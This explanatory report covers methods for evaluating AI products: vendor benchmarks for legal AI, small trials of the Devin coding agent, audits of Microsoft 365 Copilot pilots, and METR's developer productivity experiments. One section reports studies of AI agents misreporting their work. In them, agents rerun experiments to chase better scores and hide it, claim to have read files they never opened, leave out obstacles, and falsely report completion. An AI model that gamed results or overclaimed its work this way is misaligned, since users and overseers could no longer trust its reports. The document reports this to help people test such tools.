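Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* says software marked the answers with no indication of which product wrote each one. This removes favouritism, but automatic graders still make errors. For an October 2025 edition on legal research, a consortium of law firms and academics marked the answers blind against a detailed rubric. Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, alongside ChatGPT. The lawyers in the comparison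 came from a US firm and worked without generative AI. The AI products were more accurate overall, but the lawyers did better on complex questions that cross jurisdictions.

A buyer choosing among the largest legal publishers would have learned little from that edition, which didn't include them. LexisNexis took part in the first study, but after the report was written it withdrew from every task except legal research. It told Artificial Lawyer that the timing hadn't worked. At least one major vendor then took part in the research edition but didn't want its results made public, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't Play'*.

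A vendor may have a good reason to withdraw from a test, such as when the organiser tested an outdated version of its product. But letting vendors withdraw after seeing their scores skews the published results, as it did on Chatbot Arena. The organiser can prevent this by requiring vendors to agree to publication before the test starts. Vendors value good results. For example, Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* advertises that the company's CoCounsel beat other vendors' products at tasks like summarising documents.

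### Small trials of one product

Individual buyers mostly run much smaller tests. An early and unusually well-documented one involved Devin, a coding agent that its maker, Cognition, promoted as a fully autonomous software engineer. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported that their company, Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

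The team chose tasks as it went along, so the 20 tasks were not a random sample. If they had been, 3 successes would give a 95% interval of about 3% to 38%. The people who set the tasks also seem to have judged the results, knowing that Devin had done the work. They were generous in at least one case, counting research notes with code that was not fully correct as a success. Still, the team published every task with its verdict and reasons, so readers can re-mark the test. Even if all three inconclusive tasks counted as successes, Devin would have completed only 30%.

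The result contradicts the description "fully autonomous software engineer", which a buyer would hardly expect to mean one success in seven attempts. It is consistent with Cognition's benchmark score of 13.86% on SWE-bench.

The trial also revealed problems that a success rate doesn't measure. The team couldn't predict which tasks would work, so it couldn't use Devin only for those. One person spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before giving up and writing it themselves in about 90 minutes.

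An engineer at Liquid AI had a similar experience. *Testing Devin* (2024), a blog post from December, records one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, for $212 in usage fees. By April, in *Thoughts on Devin After Four Months* (2025), the same buyer called the $500 monthly subscription a good investment and compared Devin to a few interns per engineer, but still found it weak at anything slightly complex. Either Devin had improved or the engineer had learned which tasks to give it, and only re-running the original ten tasks could distinguish the two explanations. All of these results are far too old to use in judging today's coding agents.

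In a more recent test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues marked the work by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models averaged 65%, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Buyers should therefore count acceptable pieces of work separately from marks earned.

Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could now usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing solved tasks makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but it lowers the score. If all tasks counted equally, restoring the chart task at full marks would raise the score from 65% to about 68%. A buyer measuring how much of its work a product can take over should keep the solved tasks in.

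### Why an agent's own report cannot be the measure

Relying on the agent to say whether it has finished is risky, though it would be much easier. In a small example from Answer.AI's trial, Devin produced a web page with a colour theme that appeared to work. The team discovered that it did nothing only when one of them tried to change the theme.

Newer agents have the same fault. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best result was 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up,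 and Sol left them out of its own. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

In one security review in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Fable 5 reported that it had read a service's full source code. The log showed that it had opened 41 of 100 files, and it missed all four faults that the researchers had planted. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) summarise the results for 12 agents in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*. Agents left some files unopened in two-thirds of runs, and in about four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, they didn't tell the user. In runs with these undisclosed gaps, agents missed planted faults almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file.

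A model's omissions matter as much as its false statements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, acknowledges that in two tests the new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's system card lists the same weakness among its main findings. A newer version can be better at the work but worse at reporting it, which is another reason to repeat a test after an update.

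Reports may be least reliable when something goes wrong. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers withdrew a tool an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system.

It is less clear how often coding agents oversell their success in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Zhang's organisation, Transluce. Those figures count only flagrant or consequential cases, so milder exaggeration is probably more common. Still, they suggest that tests designed to catch overclaiming make it look more common than most users will find it.

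The error in agents' judgments of their own success varies too much for a buyer to correct for it. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one agent judged that it had succeeded at all of its tasks, but people who checked the output confirmed 57%. A second AI is not a safe substitute for those people. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges took confident wording as evidence that an agent had finished. On a set of tasks in everyday apps, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

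The remedy is to inspect what changed. The grader looks for a refund in the payment records, and checks a software repair by running tests that the agent could not edit. Much of this can be automated, so it takes little effort to repeat.

### The cost to a small buyer

A full comparison is expensive mainly because of the grading. Two systems tested on 430 tickets each produce 860 replies. If two graders each spend five minutes on every reply, they need 143 hours, or about three and a half working weeks for one person, before anyone repeats the test. Unlike a firm with ten employees, a large buyer can spread that cost over a big contract, and it may make payment depend on the result.

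Small customers can pool their cases into a shared test. If ten similar firms contribute 43 tickets each, they have the full 430, and each has only about 14 hours of marking to do. Together they can also put more pressure on vendors than one small firm could. However, the result describes the group's average work, which may differ from any one firm's, and vendors that decline to take part stay unmeasured. If the organiser lets the cases circulate, they effectively become a public benchmark and have to be replaced.

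A small firm can use a shared test to choose a product, then test it on about 20 cases chosen at random from its own work. Twenty cases are far too few to tell a good system from a slightly better one, but they are enough to catch a badly exaggerated claim. A system that truly succeeds 90% of the time would fail six or more cases in only about one of every hundred 20-case tests.

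## Auditing a workplace pilot, with Microsoft 365 Copilot as the example

A test on past cases shows whether a product gets the work right. The time it saves also depends on how often staff use it and what they do with its output. Many organisations therefore run a pilot, in which they give some staff the tool for a few months and measure what changes.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Four evaluations of it produced quite different results. In the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025), British civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) found small savings on most tasks but no evidence of higher productivity. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for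 Work and Pensions, 2026) estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study for Microsoft, found that workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email and regular users spent 3.6 fewer, while time in meetings did not change significantly.

The trials ran between September 2023 and March 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to today's Copilot. But much of the difference between their results comes from choices that anyone planning a pilot still has to make.

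### Who gets the tool

The Department for Work and Pensions gave out 3,549 licences, first come, first served, to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated. In a later comparison, users and non-users differed far more in their initial interest in Copilot than in age, grade or job. Keen staff may benefit more from a tool than their colleagues would, or may just describe it more generously.

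Survey results also depend on who responds. The Government Digital Service's trial covered 20,000 staff in twelve organisations, and 7,115 (36%) answered its survey. Around 80% of licence holders used Copilot in a given month, yet only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. The two measures aren't identical, but many people who ignored the tool probably didn't answer the survey. If a fifth of licence holders saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the users who responded, the average would be 21 minutes a day, not 26.

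The business department tried to limit this problem. Volunteers got about 70% of its 1,000 licences, and a random sample of staff got the rest. But the randomly chosen staff wrote only 18% of the 300 analysed diaries. Roughly 18% of this random group took part, compared with 35% of the volunteers. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, so it did not reweight the results. It did not report the same check for time saved.

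The pilot also came close to a much stronger design. It gave Copilot to about 300 people picked at random, and it could have picked another 300 the same way, left them without Copilot, and asked both groups the same questions. Instead, staff without licences took part only in a few interviews and observed sessions. Any organisation with fewer licences than applicants can assign the licences by lottery and follow the applicants who miss out, at little extra cost.

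### What people record

None of the three government evaluations measured how long staff spent on their tasks before the pilot began. Without this baseline, evaluators have to ask staff afterwards to guess how their work would have gone without the tool, and people can misjudge even whether a tool makes them faster or slower.

The Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with choices from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It calculated the average by counting each answer as the middle of its range, and the top answer as 60 minutes. Someone who lost 20 minutes a day correcting bad drafts could only choose the lowest range, which counted as 2.5 minutes saved, so the average could not be negative. However, counting everyone in the top range as 60 minutes understated the largest savings.

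The service then converted the 26 minutes into 13 working days a year. That assumes the same saving on every working day of the year, although the trial lasted three months.

The business department asked its users to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. A diary depends less on memory than a survey at the end of a trial, though the time without Copilot is still a guess. Some people misread the question and entered minutes in a box meant for hours. Scheduling had 14 entries, so a single entry of 30 hours instead of 30 minutes would have raised its average by about two hours. The evaluators checked unusual entries against people's written comments and removed those that were clearly wrong.

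### What to deduct

People throw away some of what an AI assistant produces, and they do some tasks only because they have the assistant. The business department counted both as lost time. For each diary entry, it first calculated

saving = estimated time without Copilot − time taken with Copilot.

If the person did not use Copilot's output, or would not have done the task without a licence, the department recorded a loss equal to the time taken instead of this saving.

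Here is the rule at work on an invented diary, with times in minutes:

| Task | Estimate without Copilot | Time with Copilot | Used the output? | Would have done it anyway? | Saving before deductions | Saving after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a briefing | 120 | 60 | Yes | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Summarise an email chain | 20 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| Make slides | 60 | 30 | No | Yes | 30 | −30 |
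| Summarise an optional report | 45 | 10 | Yes | No | 35 | −10 |
| Total | | | | | 140 | 35 |

The official threw away Copilot's slides and still had to make a set by hand, so the attempt wasted 30 minutes. Without Copilot, the official would not have opened the optional report, so summarising it took 10 minutes from other work. The saving therefore falls from 2 hours 20 minutes to 35 minutes.

The rule had a similar effect on the real diaries. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The largest remaining saving was on drafting documents, which fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Weighting the published averages by how often each task appeared gives a saving of about 63 minutes per use before deductions. Removing unused outputs lowers it to about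 53 minutes, and removing the extra tasks lowers it to about 27. Most evaluations based only on asking users how much time they saved would miss both deductions.

The rule can be too harsh. A summary of a report that an official would otherwise have skipped may be well worth 10 minutes. Participants also reported in the diary whether they would have done the task "this week" without Copilot, so work brought forward from the following week could count as a loss. If the official in the example had recorded 90 minutes for the slides, including the hour spent making them by hand, the rule would have deducted 90 minutes instead of 30. The result is a strict estimate of the time saved that leaves out the value of the extra work.

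A diary also doesn't show whether the work got worse, so the business department watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing which were done with Copilot. People with Copilot made slides in under 11 minutes on average, against 18.5 minutes for the others, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against a perfect 5. They were slower at data analysis, although the diaries had shown a time saving there, and much faster and more accurate at summarising reports. With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but the slide results show why a pilot should measure quality as well as time.

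### What to compare it with

The Department for Work and Pensions went further than the other two by surveying people who didn't have Copilot. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users from similar grades and business areas, using regression to estimate the difference between the groups while holding other characteristics constant.

The result depended heavily on which characteristics the department adjusted for. With no adjustment, the estimated saving was 10 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 7 to 12). Adjusting for grade, gender, age, job and health barely changed the estimate, but adding people's interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes (17 to 22). The two intervals don't overlap, since neither allows for the choice of statistical model.

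The department committed to the fuller model before collecting the data, so it didn't choose the model for its higher number. It suggests the number is higher because people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving in a plain comparison. That is plausible, but the department asked users how interested they had been at the start only after they had used Copilot for months, and people who liked the tool may have remembered being keener than they were. Adjusting for an answer that the tool has influenced can add bias instead of removing it. The department acknowledges this problem, which a short survey before the trial would have largely avoided.

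The department also doesn't make clear what the 19 minutes measures. It describes the outcome in one place as time saved and in another as the average time spent on each of eight routine tasks. Its estimates for those tasks range from 9 minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and average 19.4. So the headline figure appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour.

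The department also counted each answer as the bottom of its range, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. This keeps each estimate low, but it can exaggerate the difference between groups. If a user spends 29 minutes on a task and a non-user spends 31, the recorded times are 15 and 30, and a gap of 2 minutes becomes 15. The survey is reasonable evidence that Copilot users felt they worked more efficiently than comparable colleagues, but weak evidence for any specific number of minutes saved.

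### Random allocation and activity logs

Microsoft's study avoided most of these problems. Each of the 66 firms recruited at least twice as many workers as it had licences for the experiment, and a random draw decided who got one, so keen and reluctant workers should have been about equally common in both groups. The researchers also had permission to use activity logs from Microsoft's software, including at least four months of data from before the licences arrived. In that period, the workers who would get Copilot spent 11.6 hours a week on email and the others spent 11.7.

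A baseline also lets a pilot be smaller. Time spent on email varied a lot between workers, with a standard deviation of 6.8 hours a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 hours by comparing the two groups only after the rollout, a firm would need about

7.85 × (6.8² + 6.8²) / 1.3² ≈ 430

people in each. Most of the variation comes from some people always having more email than others, and a baseline makes it possible to subtract this. If workers' hours before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier hours cuts the number to about 155 per group.

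The 1.3 hours is an intention-to-treat estimate, meaning the average effect on everyone given access to Copilot, whether or not they used it. This is usually the right figure for a buyer, who pays for unused licences too. Workers with access used Copilot in 41% of the weeks on average, and firms' averages ranged from 6% to 75%. A worker's employer predicted their use much better than their industry or previous work habits did, so a buyer can't assume its own staff will match the average.

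Dillon and colleagues used the same comparison to calculate the 3.6 hours for regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. They divided the effect of access by the increase in regular use that access caused, because workers chose how often to use Copilot and a direct comparison of regular users with everyone else would have been unreliable. The published figures imply an increase of about 36 percentage points, since 1.29 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6. This method relies on the assumption that only regular users saved time. Over 90% of workers with access used Copilot at least once, and if occasional users saved some time too, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour estimate for access doesn't depend on that assumption.

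Even with logs, researchers have to decide what counts as time on email. In this study, a session began when a worker opened an email and could continue across gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails. It therefore included writing replies, but also any other work done in the gaps. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 of the firms in the same experiment, counted only reading time. It found that access to Copilot saved 12 minutes a week, and that using it saved 31. This study's estimate of 1.3 hours is more than six times the 12 minutes, and most of the difference must come from the definition, since the samples overlap so much. The reading measure leaves out time saved on writing. The session measure can shrink just because people deal with their email in fewer, longer batches, as Copilot users did.

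The logs also couldn't show what the workers wrote or how good it was. Workers answered about as many email conversations as before and completed no more documents overall, so the study can't establish whether they used the freed time well.

### Which differences are real

Most of the main figures can be converted to minutes per working day by assuming a five-day week. The conversions for the business department are rough because they use its rounded averages and cover only the people who returned diaries.

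| Evaluation | What it measured | Compared with | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users' estimate of their daily saving | An imagined day without Copilot | 26 |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diary entries, before deductions | Imagined tasks without Copilot | About 55 |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diary entries, after deductions | Imagined tasks without Copilot | About 25 |
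| Department for Work and Pensions | Users' estimate of their daily saving | An imagined day without Copilot | About 37 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Reported time on routine tasks | Non-users, after adjustment | 19, apparently per task |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email sessions, everyone with access | Workers who lost the draw | 15 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email sessions, regular users | Similar workers who lost the draw | 43 |
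| Dillon and colleagues, earlier analysis | Email reading only, everyone with access | Workers who lost the draw | 2.5 |

The 26 and 19 minutes measure different things, so the table doesn't show that adding a comparison group lowered the saving. The pensions department's users also estimated their total daily saving, and applying the Government Digital Service's midpoint method to their answers gives 37 minutes, more than the cross-government average of 26 for the same kind of question. The business department's figure after deductions is close to 26 only by coincidence, since its diaries gave about twice that before deductions. The department warns readers not to compare its findings with other departments' at all, because their aims and methods differed.

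The results on meetings are compatible because they measure different activities. The business department's diaries covered taking notes and writing them up, and showed a saving of 0.7 hours each time someone used Copilot to transcribe or summarise a meeting. Dillon and colleagues used logs of time spent in the meeting itself and found no significant change, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program.

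"No significant change" is fairly strong evidence here that Copilot did not greatly reduce time in meetings, because the 95% interval runs from about half a minute less per week to 10 minutes more. The business department's finding on productivity is much weaker. The department did not find robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, but it explained that measuring this wasn't a key aim and that it had collected little data on the question. Much of that data came from six staff without licences, who had noticed no improvement in their colleagues' output. They could easily have missed a real gain, so the finding doesn't settle whether Copilot raised productivity.

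### Who was independent of whom

None of the four evaluations was strictly third-party. The three government evaluations were independent of Microsoft, except for usage figures from its dashboard, but in each, a customer was judging its own trial. The Government Digital Service ran its trial as part of an initiative to increase the use of AI in the public sector. Three employees of the pensions department wrote its evaluation, with advice from the government's Evaluation Task Force and an academic at the University of Exeter. Both departments took part in the Government Digital Service's trial, so the three results partly cover the same people and don't independently confirm one another.

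Microsoft's study had the strongest design but was the least independent. Three of its four authors worked at Microsoft and the fourth at Harvard Business School. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, which were all large and interested in adopting Copilot early. The published results include a disappointing one for the program in which people used Copilot most, and random allocation made the results less prone to wishful thinking than a satisfaction survey's would be. Still, an outsider would need the company's cooperation to repeat the study, because the measurements come from Microsoft's logs.

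### From pilots to savings claims

A pilot's headline figure can influence large decisions. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rollout began in June 2026, after a trial with 30,000 people in which reported savings averaged 43 minutes a day. For 505,000 staff, that would be about 362,000 hours a day, equivalent to the working day of some 48,000 people. But this total is a forecast of savings only if new users match the trial's average and the NHS can turn scattered minutes into care or lower costs. In the pensions department's survey, 89% of users who saved time said they spent it on other work. Some of the business department's users spent theirs on training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit them but doesn't reduce the wage bill.

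The best-known figure that British ministers cite is a potential gain of up to £45 billion a year, including up to £36 billion from simplifying and automating services. The minister Baroness Lloyd gave this figure to Parliament in May 2026. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), attributes it to the State of Digital Government Review, not to the Copilot trials. The estimate covers digital reform in general, so the trials neither prove nor refute it. The following month, a parliamentary committee called the claim "minister-led hype", according to WireByte's *UK Gov Digital Savings Hype Criticized by MPs* (2026).

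Estimates as high as £45 billion informed the government's 2025 Spending Review, as Parker (2026) notes in *Measuring up*. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation. In May 2026 the institute published a briefing on how to judge such claims. Several of the weaknesses it lists appear in the Copilot evaluations, though it doesn't single out particular studies. Some surveys, including the one in the Government Digital Service's trial, don't let people answer that AI made a task slower. Studies tend to measure time saved without checking whether services improved, and they rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology. The institute also criticises the AI industry's influence over research and the tendency to publicise good results more than neutral ones. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require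 more robust evidence'*, adds that workers and the public have had little say in designing the research.

The institute recommends reporting ranges instead of single figures, checking people's estimates against observed work, and tracking errors and service quality as well as time. It also recommends longer studies, because none of the four Copilot evaluations followed workers for more than about six months, which is too short to show whether people lose interest or managers reorganise work around the tool. Parker cites the institute's research on AI transcription in social work, where social workers hoped to spend the time they saved with the people they help, but some managers suggested they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could increase output at first, then reduce it if stressed staff leave.

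An organisation that has already decided to buy can still learn more from its rollout than from most pilots. If it can't give everyone the tool at once, it can choose at random which teams get it first and, until everyone has a licence, compare them with the teams still waiting.

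## Measuring productivity by experiment, and what to do when experiments fail

Assigning licences by lottery makes the two groups in a pilot comparable, but researchers must still decide what to measure, and the comparison fails if people refuse to work without the tool. Both problems are well documented in software development, where AI tools spread early and the work leaves detailed records. Experiments with AI coding tools have found effects ranging from a 56% cut in task time to a 19% increase. By 2026 these experiments had become so hard to run that researchers were turning to surveys, logs and counts of code instead.

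### Trials linked to vendors

The best-known early figure is for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that is separate from the office assistant. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. Everyone had to write the same simple web server and was timed until the program passed twelve automatic tests. Among those who finished, programmers took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it. That is 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), or a speed factor of 2.26.

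The random draw makes this good evidence about that task. But the task was small, came with a skeleton and involved no existing software that a mistake could break. Pay also depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The researchers didn't measure code quality beyond the tests, and they acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a later in-house trial at Google, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

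*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than set tasks. It combined trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials and the researchers analysed the data. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) a developer completed each week. Developers who took up Copilot completed 26% more, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

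The average gives each trial a weight proportional to one over its squared standard error:

| Company | Developers | Increase in pull requests | Standard error | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27% | 13 points | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | 18% | 19 points | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | 54% | 43 points | 6% |

The largest trial has the least weight in the combined estimate because its teams received Copilot at most six weeks apart, which left little time to compare them. The trial at Microsoft, whose subsidiary sells Copilot, has almost two-thirds of the weight. Only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot in that trial signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial in April, earlier than planned, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. The estimate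 therefore depends heavily on a few weeks of that spring.

The 26% also applies only to developers who took up the tool because of the trial. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried it, so the intention-to-treat estimate is considerably lower. Cui and colleagues also report a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its rough estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it would lower the average from 26% to 21%.

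### METR's trial of early 2025

Developers can raise their count of pull requests without getting more done, by splitting the same work into smaller ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) designed METR's first experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, to avoid both this problem and the artificial task in the first Copilot trial.

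The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI.

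Because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, using AI could not change the number of tasks. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no reason to rush.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

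The 19% is an adjusted figure. The plain averages differ by 34%, but the coin tosses happened to give the AI group slightly longer tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + *c* × log(forecast time without AI).

The effect of allowing AI is then e^*b* − 1, so 19% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.17. The forecasts are suitable for this because the developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest and were wrong only about how much AI would help.

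In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Cheating was rare, and developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest.

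This result describes the tools of early 2025, not today's coding agents. Even for those tools, it covered only 16 people, working on code they knew very well, where AI could help least. Its finding about self-assessment will probably hold up longer, because better tools don't necessarily improve people's judgment. But people can also underestimate AI's benefit. Participants in the first Copilot trial put their gain at 35%, well below the measured effect.

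### Why the second experiment failed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval for the new developers from 15% less time to 9% more. METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up.

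The main reason is selection bias, since many developers avoided working without AI and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

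A simple calculation shows how much the missing tasks could matter. If a share *w* of the work is missing, measured by the time it would take without AI, then

true saving = *w* × (saving on missing work) + (1 − *w*) × (saving on measured work).

Suppose the measured work shrinks by 4%, but developers withheld 30% of their work and AI would have shrunk that by 70%. The true saving is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 4 = 23.8%, or about six times the measured one. The answer depends almost entirely on two numbers that the experiment cannot supply:

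| Share of work missing | Saving on missing work | Saving on measured work | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 4% | 11% |
| 30% | 20% | 4% | 9% |
| 30% | 70% | 4% | 24% |
| 50% | 70% | 4% | 37% |

METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, so it can't be used for the first column. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their work, and all developers did similar amounts, only 10% of the work would be missing.

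The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to roughly estimate the bias in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The overall speedup was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so AI seemed to help more with the kind of task that people withheld. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable results in the sample, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD presents this as a deliberately generous illustration, not a best guess. It still can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as the one that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

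Coding agents also made it hard to time the work. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 70 minutes from start to finish. Some participants told METR that they struggled to report their time when they worked this way.

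*Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review, still relies on METR's two experiments for independent randomised evidence. It wrongly states that the returning developers' result was "essentially unchanged" in the second experiment. METR's estimate for them moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

### Speed and value

Even an experiment that measures time perfectly may not tell an employer what they want to know, because people change what they do when some work takes less time. METR (2026) illustrates this task substitution with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now completes four documents and eight pull requests.

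The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so AI has raised speed by 8/6 − 1 = 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so by that measure the gain is 12/8 − 1 = 50%. Both calculations are right, but neither measures the gain in value. If a day's value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that the engineer needs both, the value rises by √(4 × 8)/√(4 × 4) − 1 = 41%.

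The differences grow as AI's effect becomes more uneven. METR's second example starts with pull requests that take five hours each and lets AI cut them to one:

| What the gain measures | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the work people did before AI | 33% | 67% |
| Value of a day's work | 41% | 124% |
| Speed on the work people do with AI | 50% | 200% |

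The order in each column holds if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt the second condition. Still, asking how long today's work would have taken without AI overstates the gain, because people would not otherwise have done all of it. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". The British business department treated such tasks more harshly in its office pilot, counting any time spent on them as a loss.

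### Surveys and transcripts

As experiments ran into problems, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap fits the theory of task substitution, and suggests that asking only about speed would make the benefit look roughly twice as large.

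The value figures may be too high as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to take part. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

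In one cross-check, the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, so people evidently valued it. But the question was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than they earned. The answers also measure what AI is worth to workers, who may be willing to pay to make their work less tedious, rather than to employers.

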